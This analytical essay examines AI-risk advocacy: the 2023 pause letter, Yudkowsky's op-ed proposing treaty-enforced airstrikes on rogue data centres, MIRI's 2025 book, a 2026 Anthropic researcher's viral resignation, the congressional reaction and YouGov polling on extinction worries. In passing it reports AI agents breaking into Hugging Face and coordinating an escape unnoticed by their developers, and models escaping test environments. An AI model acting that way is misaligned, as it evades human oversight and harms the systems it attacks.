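Musk made the letter more famous and easier to attack. Fortune (2023) opened its report of 29 March, the day after the letter came out, with him and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, although more than 1,100 people had signed by then. Struckman and Kupiec complained that almost nobody paid attention to the other signatories' opinions. Musk had co-founded OpenAI and left on bad terms, and he incorporated a rival company, xAI, in the same month as the letter. By July he had launched it, saying he wanted to understand the universe and prevent human extinction (Fortune, 2023). Readers could reasonably suspect that he wanted his competitors to stop so he could catch up.

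The institute could not easily distance itself from Musk. His foundation gave it about €3.5 million in 2021 and was its largest listed donor that year, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. He may have been sincere, since he had backed OpenAI in 2015 for similar reasons. But that would not have helped the other signatories, who had joined him in a request for restraint that he was about to ignore.

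Nobody knows how many readers dismissed the letter because of Musk, or how many heard of it only because of him. The institute's 2025 statement against superintelligence, which he did not sign, collected far more signatures than the institute lists for the pause letter. But by then far more people had used AI and worried about it, so the comparison does not show that he hurt the pause letter.

### Was it too early?

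The most thoughtful criticism comes from Victoria Krakovna, a signatory who co-founded the institute and works on AI safety at Google DeepMind. In a later online discussion about whether safety researchers should take public positions, she wrote that the letter looked "a bit premature" in hindsight. She still favours international coordination to stop the race, but argues that a pause probably can't last for ever, so the world should save it for when it would be most useful. In a few years researchers should have firmer evidence that AI systems pursue the wrong goals, and AI may be able to do much of the safety research during the pause. An early demand risks "crying wolf" and using up political will. She thinks governments would more readily agree now to pause if certain warning signs appear than to pause at once.

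Another participant answered that experts should say plainly that coordination would be better than racing, and leave politicians to judge the timing. A politician may privately want to raise the subject but wonder whether experts would support her. If experts had already said so publicly, she would know that she had their support. On this view, the statement on extinction has aged better than the pause letter because it described a danger and did not depend on a date.

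Krakovna's fear about timing has some basis. The institute had set its limit at GPT-4, and companies have since released many stronger models without a catastrophe. The drafters said that nobody could be confident the next model was safe, not that it would be disastrous, but an opponent can easily present the episode as a false alarm. Still, there is little sign that the letter exhausted support for slowing AI development. The lab employees' statement of July 2026 and Senator Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence both came more than three years later. Each new advance in AI seems to renew the demand for limits, regardless of what happened to earlier demands.

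Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a longer pause with PauseAI, thinks the institute was right to publish the letter. In the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *Holly Elmore on Pausing AI, Hardware Overhang, Safety Research, and Protesting*, she said that it would never have done so if it had listened to what "everybody" in the community was telling it, and that holding the letter back would have been a huge mistake because the public was ready to hear the message. Her campaigning means she is not a neutral judge, and "everybody" must be an exaggeration, because nonprofit leaders helped with the draft and hundreds of experts agreed to sign before it came out. But if most of the field did advise against the letter, the advisers were probably mistaken. They would have prevented a letter that prompted European lawmakers to promise new rules, and the harms they wanted to avoid are, apart from the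 ridicule, still mostly conjecture.

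## What did the call to shut AI down achieve?

The pause letter avoided the word "extinction", but Eliezer Yudkowsky had already spent a year telling readers of LessWrong that extinction was almost certain. On 1 April 2022 he posted an essay there titled "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". He wrote that nobody had a plan for controlling superintelligence that could plausibly work, and that people who couldn't face this would fool themselves with plans that relied on luck. He suggested thinking of the task as "helping humanity die with dignity".

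Yudkowsky measured dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival. On that scale, every doubling of a tiny chance counts about the same, whether from one in a million to two in a million or from one in a thousand to two in a thousand. Ten doublings would turn odds of 1 to 1,000 into roughly even odds, so enough small contributions could in principle save everyone. He admitted this but told readers not to get their hopes up.

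MIRI had been gloomy for some time. In December 2020 Nate Soares wrote that the research push it began in 2017 had "largely failed", according to a later MIRI strategy update. But the essay's title attributed Yudkowsky's despair to the whole institute. A colleague explained, with Yudkowsky's approval, that the title was an April Fool's joke and that nearly all the rest was sincere. The colleague had surveyed MIRI's researchers a year earlier, and the five who replied put the danger at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%, so three of them gave humanity a chance of about 30% or better.

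Readers reacted in opposite ways. One said the essay had helped persuade them to try to solve the problem themselves. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply calling for a more hopeful attitude, mentions a leading researcher who had lost motivation because Yudkowsky kept insisting that every plan would fail. Another reader's brother thought Yudkowsky was alarmist and slightly cultish, so he ignored everyone else's arguments as well.

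### What Yudkowsky proposed

In the essay, Yudkowsky had defended speaking plainly even if some people reacted badly, but most of his readers there already knew him. His op-ed responding to the pause letter, which TIME published on 29 March 2023, reached a much larger audience. He praised the signatories and wrote that a six-month pause would be better than none, but he refrained from signing because he thought the letter asked for too little. He argued that making superintelligence safe could easily take 30 years, and that a first failure would leave nobody alive to learn from it. If anyone built superintelligence under conditions like those at the time, he wrote, the most likely result was that "literally everyone on Earth will die".

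The next day he told an interviewer that he had assumed the public would never support a halt, until friends reported that people outside the AI industry, on first hearing about the risk, tended to say that perhaps nobody should build the thing. He still thought governments were very unlikely to agree, but it seemed foolish to him not even to say what they ought to do.

He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to new large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. Governments would shut down the large clusters of GPUs, the chips used to train AI, and track every GPU sold. They would cap the computing power anyone could use for training and lower the cap as training methods became more efficient. International agreements would stop the work from moving abroad. He wrote that if a country outside the agreements built a cluster, the others should fear a war less than the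 cluster and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

In his next paragraph, he wrote that diplomats should say explicitly that preventing extinction by AI took priority over "preventing a full nuclear exchange", and that nuclear-armed allies would accept some risk of such an exchange to prevent large training runs. So he wanted the allies to bomb the data centre even if its owner had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them. He did not propose that the allies use nuclear weapons.

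### How an airstrike became a nuclear strike

VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* missed that distinction. VICE wrote that Yudkowsky wanted the world to "threaten to nuke countries that won't stop researching" the technology. The headline was more accurate, because someone who thinks that advanced AI will kill everyone but that a nuclear war would not does prefer the war. VICE also quoted both disputed passages, so a careful reader could have caught the error.

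Futurism quoted the airstrike line correctly, including the condition about a country outside the agreement. But its headline, *Machine Learning Expert Calls for Bombing Data Centers*, which survives in a 2023 Lifeboat Foundation repost, left out the agreement and the governments. Anyone who read only the headline might have thought Yudkowsky wanted private citizens to plant bombs.

Even some readers of LessWrong misreported the op-ed. One wrote there that Yudkowsky had called for nuclear strikes on AI centres. When others objected, he reread the op-ed, found that it mentioned airstrikes and acts of war but not nuclear strikes, and withdrew the claim, saying he had misremembered. He still thought Yudkowsky was terrible at public relations and might polarise a subject that had so far stayed out of party politics. Another participant thought the correction hardly mattered, because if the allies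 bombed a nuclear power knowing that it might retaliate, it would be odd to dwell on who launched the first missile.

Yudkowsky answered his critics on Twitter on 30 and 31 March. He wrote that every law rests on force, because people who defy it go to jail, and that he had only been honest that the treaty he wanted would too. He distinguished a state's lawful force from private violence, and warned that describing his proposal as a call for violence might encourage actual terrorism. He also denied proposing nuclear strikes. He argued that countries should announce in advance what would make them fight, because vagueness about this had helped to start both world wars.

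These answers make the proposal much clearer, but most people who read the TIME op-ed, or a headline about it, would never have seen them. Two more sentences in the original could have ruled out nuclear first strikes and bombs planted by private citizens.

### Laughter at the White House

At the White House press briefing on 30 March, Peter Doocy of Fox News began by bringing up the pause letter and asking the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, whether the administration would regulate AI. Jean-Pierre took the question seriously and pointed to a set of principles the White House had published the previous October and to a "comprehensive process" already under way (White House, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre*, 2023).

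Doocy then quoted an expert from MIRI who said that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die". He asked Jean-Pierre if she agreed that this did not sound good, and the room laughed. She complimented him on his delivery. "It sounds crazy. But is it?" he asked. She repeated that there was a process, and he asked whether President Biden worried that AI could become self-aware. Yudkowsky had written that the danger did not depend on consciousness, though he had also raised the subject in an aside. Jean-Pierre thanked Doocy for the drama. Another reporter then changed the subject to what he called "a little more serious topic", an American journalist whom Russia had just detained.

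Doocy never mentioned airstrikes. The reporters were laughing at the claim that AI might kill everyone, which much of the field believes in some weaker form, so they would probably have laughed at a milder op-ed too. The claim also reached the White House within a day of publication, which nobody in the field had achieved by writing technical papers, but it had no visible effect. According to Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development*, the National Security Council had still not commented on the idea of a moratorium more than 24 hours after the channel asked.

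The briefing gives little sign that Yudkowsky damaged the standing of the people who signed the pause letter. After the laughter, Jean-Pierre repeated that the White House had seen the letter and understood its concerns.

### What his critics had against it

Some people in AI policy thought the damage was severe. In a later online discussion, one participant recalled being told by such people that Yudkowsky's mention of military force was among the worst things anyone had ever done for AI policy. They cited Twitter threads in which opponents mocked it. The threads show that the line gave opponents something to use, but they are poor evidence that it changed any official's mind.

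People in AI policy were still arguing about the line in 2025, and the rest of the op-ed lasted too. In a journal article that year, the philosopher Torres quoted Yudkowsky's prediction that everyone would die and set it beside Sam Altman's similar warning from 2015, which makes Yudkowsky look less isolated.

Another participant in the online discussion complained that Yudkowsky had written little that an official could use. He had not explained how countries would reach an agreement and track the chips, how confident they could be that somebody was cheating, or why the world should give up most of AI's benefits. National security staff would have expected an escalation ladder, a series of increasingly serious threats with bombing near the top. Officials rarely have time to assess an argument from first principles, the critic said, and want evidence or expert opinion. The critic would have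 used tests of dangerous behaviour to convince technical experts first, then used their agreement to persuade governments.

That seems to me an accurate description of what officials need, and MIRI's later draft treaty supplies some of what was missing, including numerical limits and monitored facilities. But a treaty is too long for an op-ed, and few TIME readers would have read one to the end.

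Colleagues also had to spend time clarifying his position. On the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, people who shared some of his fears repeatedly explained that he wanted governments to enforce a treaty, not individuals to attack anyone. One forum member expected the op-ed to make the field less credible to people who cared about safety but still wanted to use AI to improve the world.

The most substantial objection was that the threat would fail even if everyone understood it. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum imagined the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, giving the United States six months to dismantle OpenAI before he bombed Silicon Valley. The critic put the chance that the United States would comply below 1%. The American government would assume that Xi was bluffing, refuse to invite further ultimatums, hide its data centres and speed up its research. Xi would then have to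 back down or start a war. If enough countries feared AI to make such a threat together, they could first try sanctions or cut off the offender's supply of chips.

Much of this dispute depends on how dangerous the data centre is. If an airstrike has a 5% chance of starting a nuclear war that kills half of humanity, the expected loss is 2.5% of everyone alive. The strike then saves lives on average only if the data centre has more than a 2.5% chance of killing everyone and bombing it removes that danger. Torres reports that Yudkowsky puts the chance of extinction above 95%, which would easily justify the strike. But one LessWrong participant put the risk above 10% for the whole century and below 1% for any single system trained in the next five years, and on that estimate the strike would do more harm than good.

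These figures are invented. They leave out future generations, whose loss would make extinction far worse than a war with survivors, and they leave out a war's effect on later attempts at cooperation. Another LessWrong participant objected that people were treating nuclear war as a reset button for AI risk, when the survivors would probably find it harder to agree on anything and might hate the idea of AI safety.

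### What his defenders had for it

Yudkowsky believed what he wrote. Someone who thinks everyone will die but publicly asks only for an audit is misleading people about what he thinks the problem is. If they later discover his real opinion, they have reason to wonder what else he has left out. By speaking plainly, Yudkowsky also tested the reports he had heard from his friends. One member of the Effective Altruism Forum sent the op-ed to four friends who did not work on AI. The first found it hard to see why AI would want to kill everyone, but was willing to trust the experts and slow down drastically. The second also wanted safeguards, but thought the article was overwrought and missed steps in the argument. Four people are too few to generalize from, but these reactions are more encouraging than the laughter at the White House.

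His defenders also argued that states often use force to control weapons. They cited Israel's destruction of an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a suspected Syrian one in 2007, and noted that neither strike led to a full-scale war. These precedents are weaker than they look because neither Iraq nor Syria had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Most treaties also bind only the countries that sign them, and few include a threat of war. Yudkowsky conceded that striking a country that had never signed would be extraordinary.

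Still, people in Washington were perhaps less hostile than the field imagined. A participant who worked in policy there could not understand why anyone thought mentioning the airstrike was a gaffe. The participant wrote that in that world, the gaffe would be to call something a major threat to national security and then rule out military force.

Yudkowsky may also have made the pause letter look moderate by comparison, though social scientists disagree about how often extreme demands help milder ones. The letter's organisers could truthfully tell senators that they were asking for a six-month pause while someone else wanted a permanent one, but there is no record that this persuaded any senator.

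The clearest gains were in attention and recruits. The op-ed turned John Sherman, the video producer in Baltimore, into a campaigner, and within days Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, began following Yudkowsky on Twitter. One forum member, surprised at how far the article had spread, took this as a hint that rich people might soon pay for much more safety research. But following someone on Twitter takes almost no effort, and there is no sign that Bezos did anything more.

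The critic who wanted an escalation ladder had once feared for the whole field's reputation, but by 2025 worried about that much less. The critic still thought Yudkowsky's confidence was mistaken, but said it was fine that he had written the op-ed. In the same discussion, which was about a newer proposal for deterring countries from building superintelligence, the critic noted that the proposal's escalation ladder was not so different from what Yudkowsky had suggested. Policy analysts could evidently discuss attacks on data centres without disgrace if they presented them as deterrence.

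### The same message as a book

MIRI (2024) announced that its new top priority was "broad public communication and policy change". It had become more pessimistic about anyone solving the technical problem in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments would agree to halt frontier AI development for a very long time. Yudkowsky had been less hopeful in his note of 31 March 2023, where he wrote that he did not expect anyone to adopt his proposal and that he expected everyone to die.

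In September 2025 he and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It reached the New York Times bestseller list, as Soares had hoped when he asked readers to order early. People with no stake in MIRI endorsed it, including Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, and Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre. Shanahan recommended the book despite saying he was sceptical about extinction, which makes his endorsement more useful than a believer's.

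Reviewers disagreed about Yudkowsky's book. Mindplex's *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine* collects several verdicts. Max Tegmark called the book "the most important book of the decade", but he runs the institute behind the pause letter and already agreed with most of its argument. The New York Times reviewer was not impressed. New Scientist's reviewer found the book readable but its logic flawed, and suggested worrying about more tangible problems such as climate change. VICE had made a similar complaint in 2023, contrasting Yudkowsky's fears with facial recognition systems that had already led to innocent people being jailed.

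The book did not win over sceptics, but the debate with them improved. Reviewers mostly disputed whether superintelligence would kill everyone, whereas much of the coverage in 2023 had been about the most quotable words in Yudkowsky's op-ed, which concerned an airstrike. The book's most quotable words are its title, so even hostile reviewers had to repeat its main claim.

They had not softened their demands. The treaty that MIRI now promotes still allows military action as a last resort, but only after a long list of limits and inspections. A book also has room for the steps that one of the four friends had found missing from the argument.

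The public had changed as well. By 2025 many more people had used AI, and Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of the leading labs had all said that extinction was a serious risk, so reviewers could no longer treat the idea as one man's obsession. Nobody can say how much of the better reception came from more careful writing and how much from those other people's warnings, or whether an op-ed that mentioned the same airstrike would have caused much fuss in 2025.

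MIRI regarded the book as a success. When a potential donor asked how to judge its plans for unfamiliar kinds of work, MIRI (2025) offered the book and its publicity as the closest thing it had to a track record. One sceptic on LessWrong suspected that MIRI had found nothing new to say. Another reader replied that MIRI had at least changed its manner, because it now openly criticised AI companies and effective altruists, whereas before 2022 it had been much more willing to go along with them.

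## Why did one resignation reach Congress in 2026?

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic because it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Within about two days, senators from both parties were talking about AI risk. Coxon had never spoken publicly about the dangers of AI before, and this was his first post on X, according to The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, by contrast, had been writing about AI for more than two decades when his book became a bestseller.

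### What he said and what he left out

Coxon, 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that he thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake for civilisation. Anthropic's staff had, he thought, but raced anyway because they expected any rival to be less careful. He said that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and he urged researchers at other labs to consider demanding different conditions.

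As Stanciuc pointed out, he thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure it was under, and that private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems. He did not call the work fake, and he said in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. But he worried that a company under pressure to race would have to "cut corners" in the future. Axios called him a whistleblower, though the companies had already announced the accidents he pointed to.

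Coxon's line about the end of the decade described his colleagues' beliefs, so they could confirm or deny it. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, confirmed it and put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that senior staff were generally the most worried. He also wrote that existing methods could "nudge" a model towards better behaviour but not robustly align it. A third Anthropic safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

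These replies are good evidence that people at Anthropic hold the belief, but much weaker evidence that it is true. Hubinger's ten years run to 2036, so he did not endorse Coxon's date. The belief was not new. Nolan recalled a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe. It was unusual, though, for senior staff at a leading company to state the belief under their own names, in support of a colleague who had just quit.

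Coxon had also given up money by resigning. Anthropic's employees must stay six months before they own their shares outright, and he left after four. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that might approach $2 trillion. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's value. He still had a financial interest through his OpenAI shares, but the slowdown he seemed to want would probably have made them less valuable.

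### How far it travelled

A day after the announcement, Axios reported that the post had more than 115 million views, and The Algorithmic Bridge reported 140 million views and 700,000 likes. Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that the posts had reached 100 million people, but the true number may be lower because one person can account for several views.

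Announcements of earlier resignations drew far fewer views. When Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, resigned in May 2024, his post drew 6.1 million views, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, and his announcement had about a million views after two days. Coxon's post had roughly 19 times as many views as Leike's and more than 100 times as many as Sharma's.

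Leike's post reads quite differently from Coxon's, though Lichtenberg describes them as nearly identical. Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", which an outsider could have taken for an office quarrel. Sharma's letter was vaguer. Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’* called it cryptic and reported that he feared AI and a series of connected crises, including bioterrorism. Coxon wrote that AI might kill everyone, gave a date and named two companies.

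Plain language had not been enough to draw this political response before. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely, and put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%. He was far more eminent than Coxon, and people cited his departure for years, but politicians did not rush to respond to it as they did to Coxon's.

### Why this warning and not the others?

The colleagues' replies probably mattered more to reporters and senators than to the first readers. They let reporters quote Hubinger, who was in charge of the work Coxon said was inadequate, in what would otherwise have been a story about a researcher who had left after four months. But the thread spread overnight and Hubinger replied the following day, by Stanciuc's account, so his reply can't have started the spread.

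Readers had also just seen AI systems misbehave. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face that summer had coordinated their escape without their developers noticing, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). Models at Anthropic and Meta had also escaped their test environments. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, compared earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground. He thought the Hugging Face attack had helped dry the ground, as had results such as OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, which OpenAI published on the day Coxon resigned.

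In 2023 readers had to imagine an AI system breaking out, but by September 2026 they could read OpenAI's own account of it happening. The July statement by lab employees also followed that escape, though, and it drew far less attention than Coxon's resignation even though its signatories were far more senior. The statement asked for tools to pace development, which is harder to repeat to a friend than a claim that AI might kill us all.

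Lichtenberg's explanation is public anger about data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI. Three trackers showed opinion turning against data centres in February and March 2026, as Sharma was resigning. By September, 64% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% were worried about electricity prices. The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, one from each party, had welcomed the industry and then moved to restrict it. Local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of the year.

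People who resent their electricity bills may enjoy sharing a post in which an insider calls AI companies reckless, even though they have no special reason to believe that AI will kill them. A politician facing an election in November has good reason to agree with them. This explanation fits the dates well, but the dates come from only a handful of resignations, and nobody seems to have asked the people who shared the thread why they shared it.

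Campaigners had also spent years preparing politicians for such a moment. The Center for AI Policy, a small nonprofit, tried to persuade Congress directly to pass strong safety laws. Its director, Jason Green-Lowe, wrote that without more money it would have to close within 30 days, which would damage its relationships in Congress. He was appealing for donations, so he had a reason to stress the value of those relationships. By April 2026 other campaigners were also trying to persuade the public. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Jeffrey Ladish, founder of the research nonprofit Palisade, had appeared in a viral video with Bernie Sanders about superhuman AI. Ladish also featured in a documentary trailer that had 5.8 million views on YouTube.

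Lobbying is a better explanation of the senators' speed than of the thread's popularity. A senator who has already heard the argument or has a bill can respond to the news in an afternoon, but few of the people who saw the thread on X would have met a lobbyist.

### Cascades and luck

Lichtenberg also offers a less flattering explanation, an "availability cascade". The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use this term for a process in which people repeat a belief they have heard, and it seems more plausible to each new listener because it keeps coming up. This can happen to true beliefs as easily as to false ones, so the thread's huge audience is no evidence that Coxon was more likely to be right than Sharma.

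An information cascade is a related process in which people copy one another for sensible reasons. Suppose everyone's private judgement of a claim is right two times out of three. The first two people to speak both endorse it. The third privately doubts it, but two judgements outweigh one, so she endorses it as well. The fourth person sees three endorsements, although only the first two reflect private judgements, and he and everyone after him endorse the claim too. If the claim is false, there is a one in nine chance that the first two people both misjudge it, and then nobody corrects them. By this reasoning, the twentieth politician to call AI frightening may have added very little to what the first few said.

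The cascade explanation is hard to test because it fits any post that spreads. It still suggests that much of the gap between a million views and 115 million may have been luck, such as which large accounts shared the thread first. Another researcher could copy Coxon's approach exactly and reach far fewer people.

Coxon also wrote at a time when politicians could safely discuss extinction. In March 2023, people in the White House press room laughed at the claim that everyone would die. In September 2026, Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called the risk "scary as hell". Most of that change must have come before Coxon's thread, since Sanders had already proposed banning superintelligence. Coxon may have further widened the Overton window, the range of positions a politician can safely hold, by giving cautious politicians something to respond to.

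Sharma's resignation from the same company earlier that year is the closest comparison. But the two resignations differed in wording and in colleagues' support, and the record of accidents and the public mood had also changed between February and September, so one comparison isn't enough to separate their effects. The accidents and the anger about data centres probably made a large response possible, Hubinger's reply helped to keep it going, and chance may explain much of the rest.

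### Did Coxon plan it with others?

Lambert wrote that Coxon had coordinated an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal before posting. Some established AI researchers also knew that Coxon intended to resign, and later vouched for his sincerity.

Lambert also suspected that Coxon had told AI safety advocacy groups of his plan in group chats, perhaps that morning, and asked them to spread the word. He thought prominent politicians might have known too. He offered no proof, and said this would have been normal practice. He noticed that Joe Rogan's podcast, one of the most popular in the United States, had released an interview that day with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who warns about superintelligence. Lambert did not think this was a conspiracy, even though it looked like a well-run campaign, because nobody involved had expected the thread to spread so far. He thought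 most politicians had joined in once the subject became popular.

Even if Lambert is right, asking people to share a post is different from asking them whether to publish it. There is no sign that Coxon let anyone in the field change his wording or object to the date he chose, although their reputations were also at stake. Hubinger and Marks had to decide quickly and publicly whether to back him. His warning was well prepared for the press, but as far as anyone has shown, it was still uncoordinated advocacy.

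Some conservative outlets were more suspicious. Stauffer (2026) noted in *Real Threat or PR Stunt?* that the warnings coincided with a push for new regulation. Bolt (2026) wrote in *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* that the story had become "a lot more complicated". A week later, Crozier (2026) reported in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that allies of the company were backing organisations that warned about AI. Coxon seems an unlikely agent for Anthropic, since he accused it of irresponsibility weeks before it hoped to sell shares to the public.

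### The attacks on Coxon and on his date

Many people attacked Coxon personally. Lambert, who disagreed with him about extinction, complained that several factions were scapegoating Coxon by picking over his personal life and his X account. Such details might have helped to show whether he was a real employee, but two of his colleagues had already confirmed that he was.

An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) made the better criticism, that he had given too little detail, though it praised him for giving up his shares. It also suggested that a vague warning might make it easier for other researchers to speak, because they would not feel they had to prove everything first. Some critics thought he had done more harm than good, a view the piece rejected as too absolute.

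Others thought the timescale was too short, including Gary Marcus, who had signed the pause letter in 2023. Lambert argued against it in detail. People who expect disaster within a few years usually reason that AI now does much of the work of improving AI, so progress will keep accelerating until the systems surpass people at everything. Lambert thought they underrated how much the work still depends on people and organisations. He also expected AI to become superhuman at mathematics and programming while remaining poor at intuition and creativity. He conceded that the researchers who believed in AI early had been right repeatedly, but said this did not make their next forecast right. He considered the chance of complete extinction too low to be worth discussing, but took the risk of AI attacks on infrastructure seriously.

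A reader replied that the Hugging Face attack had already shown a serious loss of control, without AI improving itself. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the danger depends on runaway progress, but it doesn't support Coxon's date, because a system that can break into a company is still far from one that can kill everybody. The date made his warning more urgent, but if 2030 passes safely, opponents can quote it against him and probably against his colleagues too.

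On the left, Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggested that AI companies might want a slowdown because they were spending so much money, and asked why Congress did not just use existing laws. The consumer group Public Citizen was friendlier, and presented the resignation in a statement as one more sign that the companies were failing on safety.

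### What politicians did next

A few days after the thread, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed Senate leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Another Republican senator, John Kennedy, planned a bill to require an AI "kill switch". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

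The thread got senators to talk about AI, but it could not get their leaders to schedule a vote. In *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, Bullis (2026) counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers. Eleven had passed committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators admitted the Kennedy, Sanders and Hawley bills were not moving either.

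The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) made the much larger claim that Coxon had united Cruz, Republican John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar behind a bill to let regulators demand safety tests and block dangerous models. That would have been a striking change for Cruz, who had tried to stop states from regulating AI and lost by 99 votes to 1. The claim is doubtful, because in December *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identified three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI, and no such bill was among them.

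Coxon's clearest personal effect was on local politics. Julie Menin, the speaker of the New York City Council, asked him to testify on 5 October at a hearing on several AI bills, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to send representatives after her office warned it could subpoena them. One bill would give whistleblowers a share of the fines AI companies pay, and another would require outside checks on some systems before anyone could use them in the city.

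Hallas (2026), in *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate*, reported that President Trump had largely dismissed the concerns as fearmongering. Yet by December his administration was in effect approving advanced models before release, and the White House's SI Force had told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the year. Coxon deserves little credit for this, because the White House had already forced two Anthropic models offline in June, citing national security.

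By 4 December the proposals in Congress had grown stronger, but none had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft, with one Republican among its three sponsors. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act was the least prescriptive of the three.

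The FRONTIER Act is the clearest example of how far the debate had moved. Two Republicans, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, had proposed the original bill on 23 July with Trahan's support, more than six weeks before Coxon resigned. It already required independent audits and incident reports, but it also set uniform national rules to avoid a patchwork of state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). None of the December proposals would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues called this a remarkable shift in what was politically acceptable.

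That shift came after the thread, but so did many other events. Curi (2026) reported in *Washington's message to AI execs* that by late October Washington was losing patience with the heads of the AI companies. Partly because of Coxon, senators of both parties had to answer questions about AI extinction. But the bills' sponsors could have cited the summer's hacks even if he had stayed at Anthropic.

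## Did public opinion move, and did these episodes move it?

Jacob Coxon's resignation prompted senators to talk about extinction within days, but it is harder to tell whether it changed voters' minds. Most pollsters ask a given question about AI only once. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that the British polling firm YouGov is one of the few sources of comparable figures over several years.

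### One question, asked since 2023

YouGov's series on extinction begins with *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (YouGov, 2023). The title is the first half of the question, which ends "will cause the end of the human race on Earth?" Nanji's *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports the 2024 figure, and YouGov (2025) and YouGov (2026) report the later ones.

| Dates of interviews | People asked (US) | Very or somewhat concerned |
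|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 adult citizens | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 adults | 36% |
| 5–7 March 2025 | 1,132 adult citizens | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | 43% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | 45% |

Concern fell by ten points between the spring of 2023 and the end of 2024, then returned almost to its starting level. The polls from 2025 and 2026 have a margin of error of about 4 points, so a gap of less than 5 or 6 points between two of them may be due to chance. The fall and the recovery are both larger than that, but the change from 43% to 45% may be chance. The share who were "very concerned" was 19% in the first poll and 18% in the latest.

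The first poll was flawed because, before asking about extinction, YouGov asked people whether AI would overtake human intelligence and whether they supported a pause, and the pause question mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". After complaints, YouGov ran the second poll in the table and got the same result, even though it had dropped the question about intelligence, moved the pause question to the end and let people say that extinction by AI was impossible.

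That second poll also shows that "somewhat concerned" can mean little. A quarter of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end humanity. AI came fifth of nine possible causes, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%). Naming a cause seems to make people more worried, since fewer respondents were concerned about human extinction in general (43%) than about extinction by AI, which is one form of it.

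### The missing baseline

YouGov first asked its question a few days after the pause letter and Eliezer Yudkowsky's TIME op-ed, so its first result would already include any public alarm that either caused.

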